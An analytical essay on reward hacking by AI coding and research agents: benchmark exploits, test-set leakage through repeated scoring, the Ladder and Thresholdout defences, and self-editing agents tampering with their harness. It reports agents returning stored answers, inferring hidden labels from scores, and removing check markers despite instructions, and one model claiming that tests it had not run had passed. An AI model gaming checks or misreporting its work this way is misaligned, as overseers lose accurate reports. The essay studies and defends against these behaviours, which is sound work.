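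By this definition, 73.8 percent of the KernelBench runs and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench runs counted as reward hacking. These figures pool all five versions of the agent, four of which included an attempted remedy. The version without a remedy had rates of 78.5 and 44.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0 percent) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3 percent), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench ranking may be due to chance because it is based on only ten problems.

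The definition probably also counts some honest work. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times faster, the whole training becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. A kernel that takes up 2 percent of the time and doubles in speed makes the training about 1 percent faster. If the timing noise has a standard deviation of 1 percent, roughly one such kernel in six will show no gain and count as reward hacking. A team that wants faster training has gained almost nothing in either case, but the remedies differ. A stricter correctness test will stop a kernel that works only for the benchmark's input sizes. A correct kernel that hardly affects the total calls for a different choice of what to optimise, which somebody could make by profiling the training before the loop starts.

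### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues tried a simple remedy they call retrospection. The harness shows the model the run's history, including code changes and scores, and asks whether the search is exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If the answer is yes, the harness includes that warning in later prompts. The scorer does not change. In three versions of the agent, this review had a 10, 15 or 20 percent chance of running after each step. In another, it ran whenever the visible score beat the previous best. The table gives the percentage of runs that counted as reward hacking.

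| When the model reviews its own run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

The largest reductions on KernelBench, 17 and 19 points, still leave about six runs in ten with no real gain. About 15 reviews in a run help while 10 or 20 do not, which is also hard to explain. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because an exploit usually produces one, but this version did worst on ALE-Bench, about 21 points worse than the plain agent. A team would have to test the remedy on its own tasks before relying on it.

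Written instructions are no more dependable. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, the researchers warned GPT-5-mini in its prompts not to game the tests. Attempts flagged as gaming fell from 9 to 1 in one version of the agent but rose from 50 to 95 in another.

A separate model that only judges the code may do better. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems in which agents can easily cheat, found this kind of judge highly effective in clear cases, such as when an agent stored the expected answers or edited the test files. Adding held-out tests to the judge helped very little. A judge that looks for cheating is less useful when the agent has made an honest but poor attempt, which SpecBench suggests is the more common problem in large programs.

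### Whole programs built from a specification

SpecBench has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a program from a written specification and starter code. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine those features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test might need all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests, so impossible or unannounced requirements do not explain a large gap between visible and held-out scores.

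Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with Codex (using GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (using Claude Opus 4.6) and the open-source harness OpenCode (using several other models). They combined these agents with three rules for choosing which version of the program to work on next. Linear, which follows Huntley's method, always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also refines a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score. AIDE, which three of the four researchers helped develop, can branch and usually continues from the highest-scoring version.

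Most runs scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores was larger for longer programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. No gap exceeded 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 points for programs over 25,000 lines. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so length alone is a poor predictor of the gap in a particular run.

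Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps. But Claude Code, which used one of the strongest models in the study, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three rules. No rule was best for every agent. AIDE gave Codex its highest held-out score but gave OpenCode its largest gap.

When the researchers read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written each feature separately, and the parts did not work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as a reward hacking gap but say the agent was not hacking deliberately. A database that handles a third of realistic queries is still an advance on the starter code, but a visible score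 of 100 percent greatly overstates how well it works.

The gap between visible and held-out test scores is easier to interpret alongside the held-out score itself. Some attempts at a C compiler had a gap of zero because nothing worked. Another attempt, a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, had a gap of 10 points, with 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the held-out ones. Later in the same run, Codex produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. Anyone who opened the file would have seen that it contained no compiler. It scored 97 percent on the visible tests and zero on the held-out ones, and AIDE selected it over the genuine compiler.

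Such exploits may become more common as models improve, even if the average gap shrinks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* reports that stronger models gamed the tests more often. In each version of the agent, GPT-5.2 produced over a hundred kernels that ignored their input and returned a stored result, while weaker models rarely managed this. For one version, counting every rejected kernel would have raised the average speedup from 2.85 to 5.34. These findings are compatible with SpecBench's if its gaps come mostly from unfinished work, which stronger models leave less of, and if writing a convincing exploit takes skill.

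Zhao and colleagues tried giving the agent better tests by adding visible ones that combine features, with mixed results. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not satisfy so many demands on closely connected code.

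They also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside their study, under what they describe as continuous human supervision. Its developers had relied on a widely used compiler test suite of more than 900 C programs. The compiler passed that whole suite and 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3 percent of the 299 held-out ones. Nearly all the gap came from invalid programs, which it compiled instead of reporting an error. The developers' suite had checked only valid programs, so a supervisor who judged progress by it had little chance of noticing. The 83.3 percent score is probably inflated, because 150 of the held-out tests come from the developers' suite. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed about 66 percent of the rest.

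### More steps, and when to look

The kernel study gives the clearest evidence that the problem grows during a run. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent finds most of the legitimate gains early and increasingly turns to exploits in later steps.

This does not follow from the two percentages alone. A run can count as reward hacking only once its visible score has improved, and more runs reach that point over time. Suppose three out of four visible gains are unreal at every stage. If the share of tasks with a visible gain rises from 35 to 77 percent, the share with an unreal gain rises from about 26 to 58 percent, and the number of real gains also more than doubles. The researchers also do not explain why 57.8 percent is so far below the overall rate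 of 73.8 percent, even though every run had 100 steps. The two figures may use different denominators.

SpecBench shows a less regular pattern. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and widened in later steps, but under the Autoresearch rule it stayed fairly flat. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap was large throughout and often grew. The trend can also reverse when the loop rewrites the agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that later versions of an agent did less reward hacking on kernel tasks.

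On the KernelBench figures, a person who reviews only the final result sees the gap at its widest. A single early review would not be enough either, since more than half of the cases present at step 100 had not yet appeared at step 10. Delaying review may also waste every step after an exploit appears. In the experiments with GPT-5.2 and its weaker relatives, once an attempt had gamed the tests, later attempts tended to repeat the exploit.

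A simple model shows how this trades off against the cost of stopping. Suppose that an exploit enters at a random point in a 100-step run, that all later steps build on it, and that any review will find it. If a person reviews the code every m steps, the exploit wastes m/2 steps on average before the next review. If each review costs as much as c steps, the reviews cost 100c/m steps in total. The sum

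m/2 + 100c/m

is smallest when m = √(200c). A review that costs as much as eight steps is then worth doing every 40 steps, and one that costs 50 steps or more is worth doing only at the end.

By that reckoning, wasted machine time rarely justifies an interruption. In SpecBench, the Codex runs cost about $51 each, and the other two agents' runs cost $2 to $3. An hour of a programmer's time probably costs more than any of these runs, so it would be cheaper to let the loop finish, discard the result and start again. An interruption is easier to justify when each step is expensive, such as training a model, or when the loop merges changes as it goes. Once faulty code is merged, users may depend on it before anyone finds the fault, and the team has to separate it from everything added since.

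Ending the run sooner may be cheaper than interrupting it. The GPU study replayed its logs to see what would have happened if the loop had stopped working on a kernel once the kernel was close to the chip's physical limit or had stopped improving. The best stopping rules saved 19 to 43 percent of the tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) and kept at least 95 percent of the speedup, with gamed kernels already excluded. The researchers picked the best of 48 settings for each agent after seeing the results, so the savings in a new run would probably be smaller.

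A harness can also save every version and compute the held-out score at each step, without showing the score to the agent or letting the loop use it to select versions. This uses machine time but needs no human attention until the scores diverge. In the C compiler run, a reviewer with that record could have immediately found the step where the held-out score fell to zero and recovered the genuine compiler from before it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of its AlphaEvolve code-optimising agent, recommends the simpler step of checking the winners on held-out data after the experiment.

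## Research agents working against a scorer they cannot edit

GenProg's scorer used the patched copy of PHP to run its test script, and a memory-handling fault in Sakana's evaluation code let kernels avoid the correctness check. An obvious remedy is to put the scorer where the agent's code cannot affect it. Two projects from 2026 tried this with agents that do machine-learning research. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, the scoring code is in a file that the agent must not change. Researchers at Anthropic moved their scorer and the correct answers to a separate server.

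In both projects the agent could request unlimited scores. Each score depends on the hidden data, so an agent that collects enough scores can fit its work to that data without seeing it.

### Autoresearch: one file to edit, one number to lower

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) builds the loop from three files. The agent edits `train.py`, about 630 lines that define and train a small language model. `prepare.py`, which contains the data preparation and scoring code, stays fixed. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English in `program.md`.

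Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one graphics chip, so about 100 experiments fit into a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so lower is better. The fixed time makes experiments comparable no matter what the agent changes, but it also favours whatever works best in five minutes on that chip.

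According to VibeCode HQ, the agent creates a separate branch and runs the unmodified script to get a baseline. It then makes one change, commits it, trains the model and reads the score from the log. The agent keeps the change if the score has improved, and resets the branch to the previous version if the score is equal or worse. Either way, it adds a line to a table of results and tries another change.

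Karpathy's loop has no human checkpoint between experiments. The software vendor Verdent quotes its instruction to the agent, "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", since the person might be asleep. Stopping would gain little, because a bad experiment wastes only five minutes and nothing leaves the branch until somebody takes it. Karpathy also tells the agent that a tiny improvement isn't worth keeping if it adds ugly complexity, and that deleting code without losing performance is always worthwhile. The score doesn't measure complexity, so the agent has to judge it itself.

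The scorer is also protected only by an instruction. Karpathy advises users to start their coding agent in the project's folder and "disable all permissions", which presumably means switching off its requests for approval. An agent that ignored its instructions could then probably edit `prepare.py`. A person can check for this in seconds the next morning by comparing the file with the original.

*Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that one overnight session of 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of 2.8 percent. An earlier session of 89 experiments had started from the same score and reached 0.9773. The longer session began by applying changes that the earlier one had found, so only about 0.0076 of its 0.0282 improvement was new.

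Some of the kept changes may owe their place to luck, because the loop accepts any improvement on the best score so far, however small. Suppose that every edit does nothing and the scores differ only through noise. The loop keeps the i-th edit if its score is the best of the i + 1 scores so far, counting the baseline, and the probability of that is 1/(i + 1). Over 83 experiments, the expected number of kept edits is

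1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84 ≈ 4.0.

Garry's List reproduces a chart from the repository in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes, too many for noise alone to be a plausible explanation. Noise could still account for more than four of the 15, because after a large real improvement the best score is a single fresh measurement, and the next empty edit has an even chance of beating it. One of the 15 changes, a gradual warm-up at the start of training, did not help when another session tried it. Neither did a particular random seed, and changing the seed is about the closest thing to an empty edit in this loop.

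### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the agents looked for ways to train the student to do better than the teacher.

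The proxy metric was "performance gap recovered", or PGR. If w is the teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the student trained by the agent's method, and c is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels, then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels has a PGR of 1. If the teacher's accuracy is 60 percent and training on correct labels would give 80 percent, a student at 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5. Each percentage point of accuracy then changes PGR by 0.05, so small errors in measured accuracy cause noticeable errors in PGR.

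Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for both the training and test data from the agents' sandboxes. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared findings on a forum and could download each other's code.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit to the test set without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is not a held-out result.

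The agents also raised the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In the mathematics and coding data, they found patterns that revealed many correct labels without the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the candidate solutions to see which ones worked, which bypassed both teacher and student. They tried many random seeds, picked the model that scored best, and trained the next one from it. They also worked out some hidden labels by changing an answer and seeing how the score moved. After the team patched the environment, the agents found new exploits.

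Each dataset had a second test set from a different or harder source, which is a common way to catch shortcuts. In mathematics and coding, this didn't work because methods that exploited the patterns also did well on the second set. The team therefore ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to exploit.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, such as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits reappeared.

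### How a hidden test set leaks through its scores

Suppose a test set has 4,000 questions with two possible answers each, and an agent that knows nothing about the subject submits lists of random guesses. Its true accuracy is 50 percent, and individual scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the agent submits 1,000 lists and keeps the best, that list will score about 53 percent. The same selection effect makes the best of a hundred edits that have no real effect look like an improvement.

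The agent can raise its score much further by combining its guesses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) analyses a strategy that keeps every list scoring above 50 percent and answers each question as the majority of those lists do. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight agreements. With k submissions and n questions, the combined list beats 50 percent by an amount that grows as √(k/n), which a normal approximation puts at about 0.23 × √(k/n) as long as the excess is small. The table gives the resulting scores for 4,000 questions. Every list in it would score 50 percent on new questions.

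| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list (%) | Score of the combined list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 51 |
| 100 | 52 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 81 |

The combined list does so well because it depends on the earlier scores. If the agent had to fix all k submissions in advance, the probability that any score was off by more than ε would be at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 fixed submissions and 4,000 questions, there is a 95 percent probability that all the scores are within 3.6 points of their true values. With a million fixed submissions, the margin is still only 4.7 points. The combined list's score is off by 11 points after 1,000 submissions.

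*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data a scorer needs when submissions are fixed in advance and when they can depend on earlier scores. Keeping m scores accurate to within a tolerance τ takes on the order of log m / τ² examples in the first case. In the second, if the scorer returns plain averages, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to m. In the guessing example, limiting the combined list's excess to 3.6 points takes about 38,000 questions for 1,000 submissions and 380,000 for 10,000.

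A scorer can reduce this requirement by adding a little random noise to each reply. The data it needs then grows roughly as √m, so a hundred times as many submissions require about ten times as many examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues also show that the number of rounds matters more than the number of submissions. If the submissions come in r rounds, and each round can use only the scores from earlier rounds, a suitable algorithm needs about r × log m / τ² examples. A team of agents that submits a hundred ideas at once therefore needs a much smaller test set than one that submits them one after another.

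A second argument, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), is based on the number of bits in the scorer's replies. If the replies so far total b bits, there are at most 2^b possible reply histories, and the agent's next submission can differ for each. If a fixed submission would get a misleading score with probability β, the probability for a submission chosen using those replies is at most 2^b × β.

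A score on 4,000 questions has 4,001 possible values, or about 12 bits, so ten scores carry at most 120 bits. If the scorer instead replies only "kept" or "discarded" to each of 700 experiments and keeps 20, all 700 replies together carry at most about 128 bits, only slightly more than ten full scores, because there are about 2^128 ways to choose 20 experiments out of 700. A cap like Anthropic's limits the number of replies but not how much each one reveals. Making each reply less informative allows far more replies for the same worst-case leak.

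### Releasing fewer scores

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where entrants resubmit repeatedly and overfit the public leaderboard. The scorer stores the best score it has released. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the scorer releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it returns the old one. With a best score of 70 percent and a margin of one point, the scorer returns 70 for a submission that scores 70.6 and 71 for one that scores 71.4. Because scores run from 0 to 100 percent, the best score can rise by a one-point margin only about a hundred times, so an agent sees few new scores however many submissions it makes.

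With k submissions scored on n questions, the error of the Ladder's reported best score grows at worst as (log k / n)^(1/3), compared with √(k/n) for plain scores. Going from 1,000 submissions to 100,000 multiplies the Ladder's bound by about 1.2 and the error of plain scores by 10. No scorer can reduce the error below the order of √(log k / n), even if the submissions are fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own margin. It releases a score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds one standard error, which it estimates by comparing the two submissions question by question.

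They tried this version against the guessing strategy on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what the best of k random lists would show. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when agents or people behave ordinarily.

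Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues' 2015 paper, works when the agent also has training data. For each submission, the scorer compares the average result on the training data with the average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the agent learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden average with some noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the scorer stops returning results. Thresholdout also caps submissions, but it counts only those that overfit. The number of allowed submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

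According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the Ladder needs data in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. Nine agents that share their findings amount to one entrant with nine accounts. A single Ladder for the whole team, with one best score, would avoid the need for extra data.

Autoresearch does something similar, since it keeps a change only if the score beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt suggest that this habit may explain why reusing a test set often does less damage than the theory allows, because anyone who only checks whether the latest attempt is well above the best one is in effect following the Ladder. But autoresearch does not require a minimum improvement, and its agent reads the score of every experiment, including those it discards. The harness could hide the scores of discarded experiments, but the agent would then lose information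 it needs to decide what to try next.

In Anthropic's system, a Ladder would have hidden the small movements in the score that revealed individual labels and made lucky seeds less useful. It would not have stopped the agents from exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data, because those patterns also raise the score on fresh examples from the same source. The bounds concern only the difference between the score on one test set and the expected score on new data of the same kind, so they don't indicate whether that kind of data represents the target.

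### What people decided, and what acceptance required

Before a run, Karpathy chose the metric and the time limit and wrote the instructions. Wen and colleagues did more preparation. They chose the models and datasets, and tried to remove giveaways from the data, for example by balancing correct and incorrect coding solutions at every level of difficulty. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, because agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and ended with a lower PGR. But agents also did worse when the researchers went further and prescribed a fixed workflow or a list of specific ideas.

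Neither system required anyone's approval during a run. Anthropic's researchers could follow the agents on a dashboard, and they stored important logs outside the sandboxes so that an agent could not delete them by accident. They patched the environment by changing the scorer after seeing how the agents had exploited it.

After the run, both teams recomputed the result under conditions the agents had not optimised for. Karpathy did this with the changes from a separate two-day run of about 700 experiments. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that this run found 20 improvements, which together cut a larger model's training time by 11 percent. The larger model had 24 layers instead of 12. Its training time was measured as "time to GPT-2", the time eight chips need to train a model that outscores OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of language tests. This fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

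The check used a different metric, model size and training length from the search, so overfitting to the five-minute score could hardly have produced the gain. One such training run costs less than $50, at about $24 an hour for the eight chips. But the check tested the 20 changes together, so some of them may contribute nothing.

Karpathy could also judge some of the changes by reading them. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), the agents found a missing scaling factor in the model's attention mechanism and a group of parameters that lacked regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting. These look like ordinary oversights in the human-written code. The vendor Apidog reports that the next leaderboard entry, which also used changes from small runs, cut the time to 1.65 hours.

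The larger test was necessary because the five-minute score can be misleading. One of the first changes in the repository's chart halves the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which allows more updates in five minutes. But a month earlier, Karpathy had saved time on the full-sized model by raising the batch to a million tokens.

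Other users may skip separate tests of their agents' gains. Kahn describes an overnight run by Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, in which 37 experiments improved a model trained on company data by 19 percent. Kahn mentions no separate test of that gain. METR (2026) treats autoresearch's speedups as anecdotal evidence of what agents contribute to AI research, alongside more systematic evidence from benchmarks. Karpathy expects large laboratories to run swarms of agents on small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones, while people "(optionally)" contribute, although he decided what to promote in his own project.

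Wen and colleagues first took two methods the agents had developed on the chat data and tested them on the mathematics and coding data. They could adjust settings but not alter the methods. The method with the highest PGR worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker there. If the researchers chose the settings by their test scores, these results are also slightly inflated. Even so, the best method's gains evidently did not come only from the quirks of one test set.

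In a harder test, Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, using a different set of chat data. The method estimates where the weak teacher is probably wrong and corrects its labels, and it had previously reached a PGR of 0.78. This time the best configuration gained half a point, which was within the noise, so the result gave no reason to adopt the method. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's judgements poorly, and that a better way of asking might make the method work.

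One recommendation is to test agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Rerunning submissions on held-out data needs to be combined with other checks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that this method missed slightly more confirmed reward hacks than a panel of language models that read only the code and the reported score.

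In Anthropic's case, the researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if agents keep optimising only for the score, and suggest training agents to produce methods that people can follow.

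## Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents in autoresearch and in Anthropic's experiment changed training code but not their own. Other research loops revise the agent's own code. The language model stays fixed while the loop rewrites the harness around it, including the prompts, tools, memory and rules for what to try next. The loop scores each new version on a benchmark, and later rounds build on that version.

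Any loop that builds on its kept changes also keeps their faults. If the team with the bank-statement library merges a patch that mishandles refunds, every later version mishandles refunds too. In a self-editing agent, the faulty code can also affect how the agent makes its next change. Suppose an agent rewrites the tool that runs its tests, and the new tool reports a timeout as a pass. From then on, each version plans its next change using false information about which of its changes work.

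Low fault rates add up over many versions. If each accepted self-edit has a 5 percent chance of adding a fault that the benchmark cannot detect, and no later edit removes it, the chance that the code contains at least one such fault is 30 percent after seven accepted edits and 87 percent after 40.

Early self-modifying programs relied on human judgment. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that stored its own problem-solving rules as code it could change and test. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Schmidhuber later proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are impractical for real software,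 so current systems use benchmark scores instead. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) argues that the benchmark then limits how far the system can improve, because the loop has no other definition of improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a loop of this kind at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer. It begins with an archive that holds a single coding agent. That agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

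1. The program picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have a better chance, as do agents with few working offspring, but no agent's chance is zero.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark run, diagnoses its failures and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that solves over 40 percent of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
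5. The new agent joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit code. Otherwise the program discards it.

The last step sets no minimum score, so an agent that does worse than its parent still joins the archive and can produce new agents. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because a weak version may contain an idea that proves useful later. In the lineage of their best agent on SWE-bench Verified, two agents scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. The lack of a minimum score also means that the program removes a faulty agent only if the fault stops it from working.

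After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The loop had added a tool for editing parts of a file and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best. With 200 tasks, a score of 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so noise can't explain the 30-point gain on SWE-bench.

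Some of the gains carried over to other tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the first agent's 20.0 percent. If the researchers measured this on 200 tasks, the difference is only about one standard error.

Nobody approved individual self-edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored scores and code changes, and kept the full family tree so they could trace any change. The agents could not modify the archive or the rule for picking parents. The researchers found no harmful behaviour. HyperAgents, a successor, relaxes the design by letting the loop rewrite the procedure that proposes the edits.

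### Two answers to invented tool calls

The clearest example of a bad self-edit comes from a side experiment in the same paper. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes invented tool calls when its context became very long, writing a command and a plausible result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it reported that six database tests had passed, though it had not run them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the loop could fix this.

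The check relied on markers that the harness wrote to the log whenever the agent used a tool. The model tended to imitate the log, so a marker in the model's own text suggested an invented call. On each of three tasks, an agent earned one point if its log contained no invented calls. An agent that earned this point could earn a second by using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

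The run lasted 150 iterations and produced two promising agents. One, number 96 in the archive, scored 1.67, or five points out of a possible six. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use to make invented calls easier to detect, then tried several ways to reduce them. The researchers judged that agent 96 had reduced invented calls without gaming the check.

The other agent, number 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had replaced the markers with a record in a different format, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the check could not detect the tool calls that the agent was still inventing.

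The difference between the two is less clear than it looks from the scores. One remedy in the first agent's lineage was to delete invented tool calls from the output. This helps if the agent then runs the tool, but deleting the text alone would also satisfy the first part of the check. Someone has to look at what the agent does next to tell whether the deletion fixed the problem or only hid it, and three tasks provide few chances to do that.

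The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited its own code. This kind of gaming happened more often when they left the functions visible, though they don't give rates. Hiding the functions evidently wasn't enough. The agent still planned its edits from evaluation logs, and the instruction to preserve the markers hinted that they mattered.

A person could have found the weakness before the run by asking which parts of the check depended on code the agent could change. After the run, the perfect score was a reason to investigate because it had come so quickly. The edit was easy to misread because its comments described a switch to a structured format, which is a routine kind of cleanup. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know what the markers were for.

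### An audit of five systems

One such case doesn't show how common the problem is. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, September 2026) audits the run records released by five projects. Besides the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, it covers ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents; AFlow, which searches for better workflows; and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

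The audit classifies each suspect edit in two ways. The first is by its role in the loop:

- execution, which runs a version of the agent;
- evaluation, which turns the output into a score;
- selection, which decides what to keep;
- recording, which stores versions and results;
- propagation, which passes material to a later round.

The second is by the obligation that the edit breaks.

| Obligation | What must hold |
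|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion that people draw from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure |
| Authorization and access | The agent stays within its permitted limits |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents and remain valid |
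| Provenance | Each item carries the right version, run and source |
| Completeness | Nothing required is missing when a judgement is made |

For example, an edit that overwrites the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it breaks representational fidelity in the recording role. Neither classification depends on the agent's intent or on whether its score improved. Wang and colleagues call every such edit "harness tampering", so the term can include an accidental bug in the logging code. The rates are therefore closer to a measure of broken safeguards than of cheating.

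A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the auditing. The table's third column gives the share of iterations in which the model reported at least one problem. The iteration counts in the second column are calculated from the published totals and averages.

| System | Iterations (approx.) | With a finding (%) | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 450 | 73.6 | 5.2 |
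| Darwin Gödel Machine | 141 | 63.1 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 54 | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3 | 0.3 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues traced the best agent's ancestors in each run, counted the findings still active in that agent, and averaged the counts over several runs. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, problems from the first ten iterations were still present at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Shorter runs, of up to 20 iterations, accumulated few findings, and some of AFlow's final agents had none. ADAS's records don't show which agent descended from which.

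Findings can accumulate even if selection doesn't favour bad edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so three typical edits would add about 3.5 to a line of descent. HyperAgents averaged 0.94, so its 5.2 findings correspond to between five and six typical edits. One would expect these totals if the loop kept edits regardless of their problems, as long as scores didn't suffer.

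### How far the audit's rates can be trusted

Wang and colleagues had no verified labels for real edits, so they tested auditors on edits they had planted. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits at the same place. One edit in each pair broke an obligation, and the other did a similar job properly. The auditor Luna found 74.9 percent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the good ones.

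It is tempting to correct the published rates with these two numbers. If r is the true share of iterations with a problem, and each iteration contained a single edit to judge, the auditor would flag

0.749r + 0.063(1 − r)

of them. Solving for r gives 17 percent for AFlow, 34 percent for ScientistOne, 83 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 98 percent for HyperAgents. For ADAS it gives 114 percent, which is impossible.

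The correction fails because the error rates apply to single edits, while an iteration may contain many. If an iteration has k harmless edits and Luna wrongly flags each with a probability of 6.3 percent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.937^k.

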